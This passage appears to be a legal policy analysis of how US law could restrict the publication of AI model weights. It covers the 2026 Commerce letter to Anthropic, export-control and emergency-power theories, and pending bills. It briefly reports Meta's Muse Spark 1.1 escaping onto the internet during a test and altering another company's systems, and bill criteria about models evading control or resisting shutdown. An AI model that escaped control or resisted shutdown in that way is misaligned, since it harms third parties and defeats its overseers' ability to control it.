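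Its other ground was section 744.22(b), which covers military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a few embargoed countries. BIS may act if an item could be used in work on listed military equipment or could reach a military-intelligence body such as Russia's GRU. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for this concern, but the firm found no precedent for using the rule to require a licence for every foreign person in every country. Harvard Law Review adds that the letter did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

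Commerce can partly answer the complaint about geography, because the rule covers the risk of diversion and a Chinese officer can open an account through a front company in Canada. That risk would justify controls on some sales outside the named countries. It less clearly justifies barring a British engineer at Anthropic's own office, a restriction Lutnick dropped for Mythos 5 within two weeks.

### Whether online access is an export

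Both grounds depend on an export or a transfer, but Anthropic's customers only used the models through its servers. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if the user does not receive the software's technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June. A 2016 BIS rule added that a release has to reveal technology, so potential access to it is not enough. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to remote access.

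Commerce could argue that access to a model can give away the technology, because a foreign laboratory can use the model's answers for distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and others of doing this. Harvard Law Review counters that the deemed-export rule exempts object code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's answers a controlled release.

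Rozenshtein also suggests that the EAR could cover the model's answers. The EAR already control some equipment and software for cyberattacks, so working attack code from Fable 5 might count as technology needed to develop or use such tools, and the user plainly receives that code. This theory could support a licence requirement for certain dangerous outputs. But it fits the June letter poorly, because the letter named the models, not a category of answers, and most of what Fable 5 produced had nothing to do with hacking. Commerce would have had to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which was the fact in dispute.

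The old advisory opinions and the 2016 rule support Anthropic's position, though an agency can change its interpretation if the statute allows the new reading. BIS did not explain in the letter why it had changed its interpretation.

### Commerce's defence and the questions from Congress

Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the letter at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had warned the White House. He said the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call." He said CAISI, Commerce's AI testing centre, does that kind of assessment, not BIS.

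Kessler said the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS does not need their approval to send an is-informed letter. That is a reasonable defence of a notice under section 744.22(b), but it does not answer the objection under section 4817, in which Congress made the other departments part of the identification process.

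Members of both parties had already asked about this. On June 18, Representatives Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu sent Lutnick twelve questions, listed in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked for every legal authority behind the letter and the facts behind the finding of a military-intelligence risk. They also asked who had tested the models, and whether officials had given Anthropic the evidence and a chance to fix the problem before the order. The questions also covered how the order would end, including what criteria Commerce would apply and who in the administration would decide.

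The fifth question, which matters most for open weights, was whether other public models, "including open weight models", had the same capability and remained unrestricted, and whether Commerce had tested all models against the same standard. A developer challenging a letter about its own weights would ask the same thing.

At the hearing, the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that the administration was increasingly making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Kessler said he expected more rules on frontier releases but doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security". He said companies now knew that BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not use the voluntary review in the June executive order. That threat may already have influenced OpenAI, which released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of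 partners on June 26 after the government asked it to, without a public order of this kind.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

The courts never ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. Legion used Fable 5 to build and run its product, and its development team worked from Canada, so the order applied directly to its staff. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the judge to set the order aside. Legion also planned to seek a preliminary injunction to block enforcement during the case.

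Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), it argued that the directive exceeded the government's powers under ECRA and IEEPA, and that neither the statute nor the regulations supported treating use of a model as a "release". Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials, which IEEPA protects from control. This last argument might be stronger for a published model than for a paid online service, because weights that anyone can download look more like a publication.

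*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on July 7 that Legion dropped its claims after Commerce lifted the controls. The withdrawal left the dispute over online access unresolved. With no judgment against it, Commerce could send a similar letter and again withdraw it before a judge ruled.

### A letter to a company about to post weights

Suppose an American developer announces on Monday that it will publish on Thursday the weights of a model with strong hacking capabilities. On Tuesday, the Commerce Department sends the developer a letter like the one Anthropic received.

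The government would have a stronger case on the June letter's weakest point, because anyone who downloads the weights receives the model itself, so the advisory opinions on remote access would not help the developer. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls. In June, a control on weights alone would have affected only Anthropic employees who handled them and were neither citizens nor permanent residents, and it might have kept some of them from fixing the problem that worried the government. With an open release, it would affect every foreign downloader. The government could also show the danger of diversion more easily, because a military-intelligence officer could download a copy without opening an account.

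The main obstacle is the exclusion for published material. Section 744.22(b) applies only to an item "subject to the EAR", and published weights are not. While the weights are still private, Commerce could require a licence to send them to a partner in Germany. But the exclusion probably protects the first public upload, in which case Commerce could not require a licence for it. BIS could amend the exclusion, but not by sending a letter to one company. If Commerce relied on section 4817 instead, the developer could invoke the protection for informational materials, as Legion did.

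Commerce also could not repeat its June bargain with Anthropic for an open model. Anthropic got its models back partly by adding a classifier and promising to report malicious activity. Both measures depend on the developer running the model on its own servers, and an open release gives up that control. Commerce might accept a delay for tests, or the removal of dangerous material from the training data, but if the tests confirmed its fears, the developer would have little to offer except keeping the weights private. The restriction that lasted 18 days for Anthropic could then become permanent for an open model, even if no official had written a release ban.

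A developer could challenge the order under the First Amendment, since an order that stops publication in advance may be a prior restraint. It could also argue that officials had singled it out for its views. Anthropic won on that ground in a separate case. The Pentagon had labeled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In August 2026, a federal judge in California found the label to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the government's record as "slim". The ruling did not concern export law, and a letter backed by solid test results would be easier to defend. But a judge may still ask why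 officials sent an order only to that company, especially if a rival's equally capable model is still available.

The letter would also leave other developers free to publish. If a second American company planned to post a similar model the following week, BIS would have to learn of the release in time and send another letter. It can expect some warning from large companies that already show their models to officials, but a start-up or university group may give none. A developer that fears a letter also has a reason to upload its model before announcing it.

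Most large companies would probably obey anyway. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the letter it received but still shut down both models the same evening, because the penalties were severe and it had customers, investors and a planned stock listing to protect. A non-profit laboratory with no sales to lose might be more willing to disobey, although its staff could still face prosecution. If the laboratory obeyed and later won in court, it would have lost months in which other developers could publish something better.

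## Executive orders and emergency powers

The Commerce Department's letters go to one company at a time. To stop every American developer at once, a President might instead sign an executive order forbidding them to publish the weights of frontier models. But an executive order instructs officials, and it binds developers only through a power that the Constitution or a statute already gives the President. With sanctions, for example, the President signs an order under a statute, the Treasury Department writes rules to carry it out, and a bank that ignores the rules violates the statute.

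### An order with no statute behind it

The leading case on presidential power is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Truman cited only his general powers under the Constitution and laws, and the Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3.

Courts now rely mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorts presidential actions into three categories. The President's power is greatest when Congress has authorised what he does. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where whether the action is lawful depends on the circumstances. His power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, because he then has only his own constitutional powers, minus any that Congress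 holds over the same subject. Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category because Congress had passed laws on seizing private property and Truman had followed none of them.

No statute authorises an order that simply forbids publishing weights, so such an order would fall outside the first category in Justice Jackson's Youngstown concurrence. The government would argue for the second category, which covers congressional silence, because Congress has never said whether developers may publish weights and the President has wide powers over national security and foreign affairs. A challenger would argue for the third, which covers orders that conflict with the will of Congress, because Congress has chosen to license exports and has separately protected the international exchange of information. That argument is good against an order that blocks foreign downloads, but weaker against one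 that blocks release inside the United States, where Congress has mostly been silent.

The President would probably lose in either category. Even in the twilight zone, he needs constitutional power of his own, and none clearly lets him forbid a private company from publishing its own work in peacetime. As commander in chief, he can control models that the military owns, but the Supreme Court held that this role did not let Truman seize private steel mills during the Korean War. Just Security similarly argues that courts would immediately block compulsory permits for AI models without plausible statutory backing.

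### IEEPA and the foreign interest

A President would most likely cite the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 law behind most American sanctions. The Supreme Court summarised its conditions in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The President must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from outside the United States. He may then regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national "has any interest".

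Suppose a company trains a model in Texas and plans to post the weights. The government could probably satisfy the first condition by pointing to foreign hackers who would download them, since courts seldom second-guess a declared emergency. This would be harder if officials mainly feared attacks by Americans.

The second condition is harder to meet because the company owns the weights outright before release. The government could cite the company's foreign shareholders, or the licence rights that foreign users acquire by downloading a copy. Courts have read "any interest" broadly in sanctions cases, so these arguments might succeed. But a foreign user's interest begins only at download, and a company that gave its weights only to verified Americans would create no such interest. IEEPA therefore has much the same gap as the export-control statute, ECRA.

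There is a precedent for using IEEPA against published software. The export statute before ECRA lapsed for most of the years between 1994 and 2018, and Presidents used IEEPA to keep the export regulations in force, including those on encryption code. This precedent supports requiring a licence to post weights where foreigners can get them, but it has little bearing on domestic releases.

IEEPA also lets the President demand records and sworn reports on any transaction it covers, according to the official text on govinfo. He could use this power to make a hosting site report which foreign accounts had downloaded a model, but the reports would come too late to prevent those downloads.

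### The Berman Amendment

The Berman Amendment of 1988 bars the President from using IEEPA to regulate or prohibit the import or export of "informational materials", even indirectly. The original list, which the legal site CustomsMobile reproduces, included publications, films, photographs and tapes. The exemption did not cover materials already subject to certain export controls or covered by the espionage laws. In 1994 Congress extended the exemption to any format or means of transmission and added compact disks and CD-ROMs to the list.

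No court has decided whether model weights qualify for the exemption for informational materials in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. A developer would argue that a weights file is information anyone can copy and study, and that the exemption's 1994 wording covers downloads. It would help the developer that the file is complete before anyone downloads it, because Treasury applies the exemption only to existing material. The government would answer that people download weights to run them, like other software. Treasury's Iran sanctions rules deny the exemption to software subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), but published weights are not subject to them. To rely on that rule, the government would first have to narrow the EAR's exclusion for published material and then defend the narrower exclusion.

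The 1994 text still denies the exemption to some export-controlled items, but it identifies them by citing sections of an export statute that Congress repealed in 2018. A court would have to decide whether controls under ECRA count in place of controls under the repealed sections.

The closest test so far came in 2020, when President Trump used IEEPA to forbid transactions with TikTok's Chinese owner. The government argued that it was regulating business dealings, not users' videos. Two federal judges blocked the restrictions, in part because the videos were informational materials and the ban would have indirectly stopped their exchange. If weights also qualify as informational materials, a release ban would be easier to challenge than the TikTok order because it would restrict the protected material directly. Congress later passed a TikTok statute that did not depend on IEEPA.

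### What the tariff ruling changes

In *Learning Resources*, decided in February 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The Court treated tariffs as taxes and found that none of the nine verbs in the statute includes raising revenue. This reasoning affects a release ban only slightly, because a ban on publishing raises no revenue and "prohibit" is one of those verbs. The majority gave blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples of what the statute allows, and it declined to define the outer limits of the power over imports.

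A challenger could make more use of the majority's description of IEEPA as a tool for sanctioning foreign actors or controlling Americans "engaged in foreign commerce". A developer that gives weights to other Americans is not a foreign actor and is not engaged in foreign commerce.

Chief Justice John Roberts also applied the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress. He wrote that emergency statutes are not exempt, and he gave weight to the fact that no President had used IEEPA for tariffs in half a century. A developer could make the same argument against a ban on domestic publication. But only two other justices joined that part of the opinion, and three members of the majority thought the ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Roberts also based his answer to the foreign affairs argument on the fact that the Constitution gives Congress alone the power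 to impose tariffs in peacetime. A lower court could find the major questions reasoning persuasive but would not be bound by it.

### The rules on foreign technology

Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in 2019, uses IEEPA to protect American networks from foreign technology. It covers information and communications technology designed, made or supplied by companies under the control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary". The Commerce Department's rules name China and Russia among the adversaries. The department can review a transaction, hear from the companies involved, and then forbid it or attach conditions. In 2024 the department barred Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, from selling its software in the United States.

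These rules fit a Chinese open-weight model fairly well. If an American cloud company hosts DeepSeek's weights, technology supplied by a Chinese company enters American systems, and the foreign interest is clear. Commerce could try to forbid the hosting. The rules might also cover an American start-up that publishes a fine-tuned copy, since a Chinese company designed most of the model.

The order would not cover weights that Meta or OpenAI posts itself, because no foreign adversary designed or supplied them. Harvard Law Review makes a related objection to using the order as a basis for the June restrictions on Anthropic. It argues that the order was meant for imports and requires officials to identify particular adversaries. To cover American releases, a President would have to drop the test of who supplied the technology. That would leave an ordinary IEEPA order, with the difficulties over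 foreign interest and informational materials.

The Berman Amendment protects imports as well as exports, and the rules depend on IEEPA, so the amendment could also defeat a ban on downloading Chinese weights. A paid service that runs on servers in China would be easier to restrict than a free file.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to supply the Korean War. It lets the President allocate materials and facilities, pay for new production, collect information about industry, and make companies fill defence orders before others. Most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them, so anyone drafting an order under the Act has to check which are in force.

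President Biden used the Defense Production Act's information-gathering power in Executive Order 14110 to require developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs, their safety tests and who possessed the weights. This shows how the Act can reach AI companies, but the reporting requirement did not prohibit anyone from publishing a model.

A ban would have to rest on the Act's power to allocate materials. A government lawyer could argue that weights are a "product", which the Act's definition of materials includes, and that the President may therefore decide who receives them. But the President may control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if he finds that it is scarce and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. Because copying a file does not use it up, the Pentagon would have as much of the model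 after a public release as before. The government would be objecting to the model's wide availability rather than to any scarcity.

The Act is better suited to a voluntary arrangement. It allows companies to make agreements with one another for national defence under government supervision, and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. The leading laboratories could use this to promise jointly to withhold certain weights, which might otherwise look like cartel behaviour, but developers that did not sign could still publish theirs.

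### The order of June 2, 2026

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invokes none of these powers. It opens by citing the Constitution and the laws in general, and it instructs only officials. It gave three departments 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

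The departments also had to design a voluntary review. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. This sequence suits a company that widens access in steps, but a developer that posts its weights on the first day would have to add a trusted-partner stage to follow it.

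Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the clause rejects an AI regulator modelled on drug regulation, while the order sets up the benchmark such a regulator would need. A later ban could use that benchmark, but developers would have trouble checking their models in advance because they cannot see the test.

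Under the clause, this part of the order creates no licensing power, but Commerce keeps any power it already has under another statute. Commerce could therefore send its export-control letter to Anthropic ten days later without violating the order.

### The unpublished framework and open weights

The administration reportedly finished the review framework in early August and kept it private. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported on August 5 that the framework exempted American companies' open-weight models and that the White House had no plans to publish it. The Daily Signal reported that month that officials were considering extending the framework to open models. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models it covered and who had seen it. The evidence for the exemption therefore comes from press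 reports, and nobody outside the process can check its wording.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes open models' exemption from the review partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. The campaign defended open models in general after some officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese ones. MacCarthy agrees that banning all open models would be a terrible idea but thinks they should go through the same review as closed models.

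MacCarthy's best example is Meta's Muse Spark. During a security test, a mistake by the testing company let version 1.1, a closed model, get onto the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why that plan should exempt version 1.2 from the tests that version 1.1 needed.

Opponents reply that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning or distillation. A better answer is that reviewers can test the model with its safeguards removed. The case for review before release is also stronger for open weights, because nobody can withdraw them if reviewers miss something.

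### A voluntary review or a licence

The White House presents its policy as cooperation. In the June order, it promises to work "collaboratively with the private sector" and criticises burdensome regulation. When the President signed another order in September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

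On June 26, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the government's steps together amounted to a licence, though no single one did. It cites the Anthropic letter and OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limit "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to make the model generally available. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

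This is good evidence that OpenAI waited for permission, but it doesn't show what officials would have done if the company had refused. The restrictions on Anthropic came from export law, which is separate from the order. However, Kessler's warning to companies that stayed out of the review linked export law to the order. Given that threat, "voluntary" poorly describes the choice a large company faces.

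Unlike an ordinary licence, the arrangement still has no published criteria, no deadline that binds the government and no appeal. A company that complies with an informal request also has no written refusal to challenge in court. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the administration's case-by-case interventions a "shadow AI policy". The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects that secret standards would let officials favour a political ally or a company in which they had invested.

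Developers that want to publish weights face less pressure. Their models are reportedly exempt from the review, and the exclusion for published material makes an export-control letter harder to defend. A company such as Meta or Nvidia may still comply because it has other business with the government, but a small laboratory may have no such reason.

### The September order and the accord

Executive Order 14434, signed on September 29, told agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order imposes no duties on private companies and has no penalties. For now, the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one. The order also gave the President's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress to enact, but did not specify whether the proposal would become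 public. If Congress adopted a broader or narrower definition, that could change the scope of any law, including a release ban, that relies on the current one.

The same day, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with the President. They promised internal controls on dangerous capabilities, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a supervisory committee of the board. None of these commitments forbids publishing weights, though an auditor might ask how a company tested a model before releasing them.

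Trump then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which told laboratories to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027.

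The accord has no penalties of its own, but Arnold & Porter point out that a company may face claims for deceptive practices if it breaks a public promise, or an action by the Securities and Exchange Commission if it misled investors. A company that advertised its testing under the accord and then posted an untested model would run that risk.

### Contracts, grants and land

A President can discourage open releases without forbidding them by changing what the government buys. He could tell agencies not to use a particular open model, in which case its publisher would lose some customers but the weights would stay online. He could go further and refuse contracts to any company that publishes weights above a threshold. For a company with large federal sales, such as Microsoft or Google, that might work almost as well as a ban, but it would not affect developers that don't sell to the government.

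The legal basis for the broader condition is uncertain. A 1949 statute lets the President set purchasing policies that make federal contracting economical and efficient. President Biden used it to require COVID-19 vaccination for contractors' employees, and several appeals courts blocked the requirement because they thought the link to efficient purchasing was too weak. A rule that agencies may buy only secure models is clearly linked to purchasing, but a rule about what a supplier publishes for other people is much less so. If officials used the condition to punish a company for its views, they would also face the objection that defeated the Pentagon's "supply-chain risk" label for Anthropic.

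Arnold & Porter suggest the less conspicuous option of writing the September accord's commitments into government contracts. An agency could require each AI supplier to have an outside audit of its release decisions. This would extend the commitments to suppliers that never signed the accord.

Grants give the government influence over universities and non-profits. In 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised the Allen Institute for AI $152 million to build open models. A later administration could instead require grant recipients to keep their models' weights private, but the agency would need authority from Congress, and the Constitution limits such conditions. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS abroad must adopt a policy opposing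 prostitution. The government may decide what its money pays for, but it may not use a grant to control what the recipient says elsewhere. If weights count as speech, an agency could stop a laboratory from releasing a model the agency paid for, but could not easily stop it from publishing one trained with private money.

The president can also exert influence by setting terms for the use of federal land. In January 2025 President Biden issued an executive order offering sites for AI data centres on terms that included security standards for the model weights stored there. President Trump revoked the order that July.

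### How long an order lasts

A later president could cancel the voluntary review as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's main AI order. Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), lists ending Biden's policy among his achievements. A regulation Commerce had issued under a cancelled order would formally remain in effect, but officials could stop enforcing it at once, as they did with the AI Diffusion Rule.

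An emergency under IEEPA ends after a year unless the President renews it, and he can end it sooner. Congress can also end it, but only by passing a law, which in practice takes enough votes to override a veto.

Such reversals matter more for open weights than for most things a President regulates, because a successor who restores a release ban cannot recall models posted while it was lifted. A successor who restores a tariff, by contrast, can collect it from then on. If a President lifted the ban for only a week, developers could post every model they had been holding back, so a developer subject to an order could keep its weights on a private server and wait for the next election.

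## An Act of Congress

The rules, letters and orders available under existing law are all hard to apply to an American company that gives weights only to other Americans. Congress could ban that release directly and make it punishable by prison. The bills closest to such a ban deal with dangerous AI in general and mention open weights only in passing, if at all.

### What only Congress can supply

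The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states and with foreign countries. Posting weights online falls within that power, because the file travels over interstate networks and competes with models that companies sell. The power probably also covers a non-profit laboratory that charges nothing. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court let Congress forbid patients to grow marijuana for their own use, because homegrown supplies could affect the national market. However, in *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Court struck down a ban on guns near schools, partly because prosecutors did not have to show any connection to interstate commerce. Drafters now usually write the connection into the text. The FRONTIER Act, for example, covers only models that someone makes available or uses "in interstate or foreign commerce".

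A statute that expressly let a named official forbid the publication of model weights would also answer the major questions objection, because it would give the clear permission that courts look for. Congress would still have to give the official an "intelligible principle" for using the power, though courts rarely find one missing. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld, 6–3, a law that lets the FCC set charges on the telecommunications industry without a fixed cap. Opponents might still challenge a bill that let Commerce ban any model it considered "dangerous", so listing the hazards and stating a level of harm would be safer.

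Only Congress can make conduct a federal crime. Commerce can use the export statute's prison terms to enforce an export rule, but it cannot extend them to a release that involves no export. Congress can also decide who imposes fines. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people have a right to a jury when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks civil penalties against them for fraud. The FRONTIER Act avoids a dispute over jury rights for emergency orders by having the Attorney General sue for penalties in federal court.

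The First Amendment binds Congress as well as the President, so passing a statute would not settle whether a ban violates freedom of speech. Congress also cannot easily force a reluctant administration to act. Under most of the 2026 proposals, an official "may" block a model, so an official who disliked the policy could leave the power unused. A flat prohibition would apply without any official's decision, although the Justice Department could still decline to prosecute.

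### Stopping a release tomorrow under the FRONTIER Act

Suppose an American company with billions of dollars in revenue announces that it will post the weights of a new model tomorrow. It trained the model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and its own tests show that the model can break into well-defended networks without human help.

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the deployment of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, without a technical assessment. The Secretary could also skip advance notice by explaining in writing why there was no time for it. The order would take effect when the company received it, so it could stop an upload the same day. It could apply to "particular means or channels of access", which would allow the Secretary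 to forbid downloads of the model but leave the company's online service running.

The Secretary would have to identify a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve (1) help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, (2) a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or (3) a model that evades control. The hacking results in the example would be good evidence of the second danger.

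The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" risk, and the risk begins with the upload even if the attack comes months later. The company would argue that the risk is not imminent, since an attacker still has to download the model, adapt it and choose a target. If a court rejected that argument, the imminence requirement would rarely stop officials from acting against a company about to publish weights. That would make the power more useful against open releases than against closed models, where officials can wait for signs of misuse.

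A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the weights offline, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding and its factual basis. If the company asks for a hearing, he must disclose the information he relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A final order lasts 90 days, but he can renew it any number of times on a new finding, so the FRONTIER Act could keep a model unpublished for years.

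Renewal would probably become harder over time, because once other developers had published models with the same abilities, the company could argue that its own model no longer added a material risk. The order must also describe any corrective action that would remove the danger, though for open weights the only option may be to retrain the model without the dangerous ability.

The bill contains another route that needs no finding of imminent danger. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it decides whether to deploy a model. If the company in the example had promised never to publish the weights of a model with serious hacking skills, the Attorney General could seek an injunction to enforce that promise and penalties of up to $1 million a day. The company could avoid this by promising less, as long as it met any minimum set by regulation. The FRONTIER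 Act is otherwise written on the assumption that developers will publish some weights, since its cybersecurity duty covers only "nonpublic model weights".

Section 8 would also bar anyone in the federal government, including the President, from using any other means to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A letter like the one Commerce sent Anthropic would be unenforceable if it rested in substantial part on that ground. A letter based on a slower danger, such as gradual help to a foreign army, might still be enforceable.

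### Asking a judge first

The bill reported in mid-October 2026 is an unnumbered draft that Anthropic circulated to a few congressional offices. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says Commerce could ask a federal court to block a model only if the model created a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above the same limits of 50 people or $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. CNA adds that the request would go to the federal district court in Washington and that no other department could suspend a model.

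Under this draft, Commerce might be able to stop a release planned for the next day, but only if it had its evidence ready the night before. Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours if the law allows one in such a case. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to Commerce, and a developer could post its weights well before that deadline unless the law made it wait.

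Safety advocates attacked the draft. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that it would arguably make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is now. That criticism is fair for closed models, because Commerce took Fable 5 offline in one evening without asking a judge. It is less convincing for open weights, because the exclusion for published material leaves Commerce with little power over a public upload today, and even a slow route through the courts would give the government another way to act. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA.

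Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since the draft would protect it from another letter like the one in June. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the company's earlier policy framework, on which the draft is based, would cover developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. The framework would therefore cover an open-weight laboratory that spends heavily on research but gives its models away, which the FRONTIER Act's test for large developers would leave out.

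### Testing as a condition of release

The Hawley-Blumenthal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let the government act against the company in the example without evidence that its model was dangerous. The act would bar developers from deploying a system trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they join an Energy Department testing programme and supply the materials the department requests. If the company had refused to join, the government would need to prove only that the company refused, trained the model with more than 10^26 operations and released it.

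If the company had joined, however, the government could not use the bill to stop the release, even after terrible test results, because the bill makes participation the condition for release and gives the department no power to fail a model. The fine might not deter a large company either, since some developers could pay the minimum of $1 million a day, or $365 million for a year of violations. To turn the bill into a release ban, Congress would have to make deployment depend on the test results.

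### Banning superintelligence

The Sanders-Casar bill would make it unlawful to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, so its effect on an open-weight model would depend on whether the model counted as superintelligence. The sponsors' summary defines the term broadly, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists more concrete criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured computer systems without authorisation and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down.

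The model in the example would already be illegal if meeting any one of those criteria were enough, because it can break into networks. If a model had to meet all of them, prosecutors might have no case against it. The shutdown criterion presumably refers to a model that resists its operator. An official could try to stretch it to cover published weights, since nobody can shut down every copy, but that is an effect of the release rather than an ability of the model.

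The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and review procedures in place. The company could argue that it had finished developing its model before the pause and was only publishing it. Once established, the agency could remove this loophole by requiring a review before deployment. Besides prison terms for individuals, the bill includes a penalty for companies that Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

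### Shutdown duties as indirect bans

The AI Kill Switch Act's duty to "[m]aintain a technical capability" for shutdown, which Crowell & Moring quotes, could work as a ban on open release if it covers downloaded copies. The government would then have to prove only that the Act covered the company and that the company could not shut those copies down, without having to show that the model could hurt anyone.

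The Act's other power, a shutdown order from the Secretary of Homeland Security, would be less useful. Crowell & Moring describe it as applying when systems cause certain catastrophic incidents, which would be too late for open weights because they would already be public. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes it as covering systems capable of causing "catastrophic harm". If that broader description is right, the Secretary might be able to act before the weights are uploaded, provided he could show that the model was capable of such harm.

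A shutdown requirement could indirectly ban open weights, but a legislature can prevent this by limiting the requirement to models and copies under the developer's control. The final text of California's vetoed SB 1047 included this limit, under which a developer could publish weights and would have to be able to switch off only its own servers. If a federal statute lacked the limit, a developer could still argue that Congress would not use a technical clause to ban open models, citing the Supreme Court's statement in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) that Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes". That argument would be weak if the text plainly covered every copy, so a legislature that wants either result should state it.

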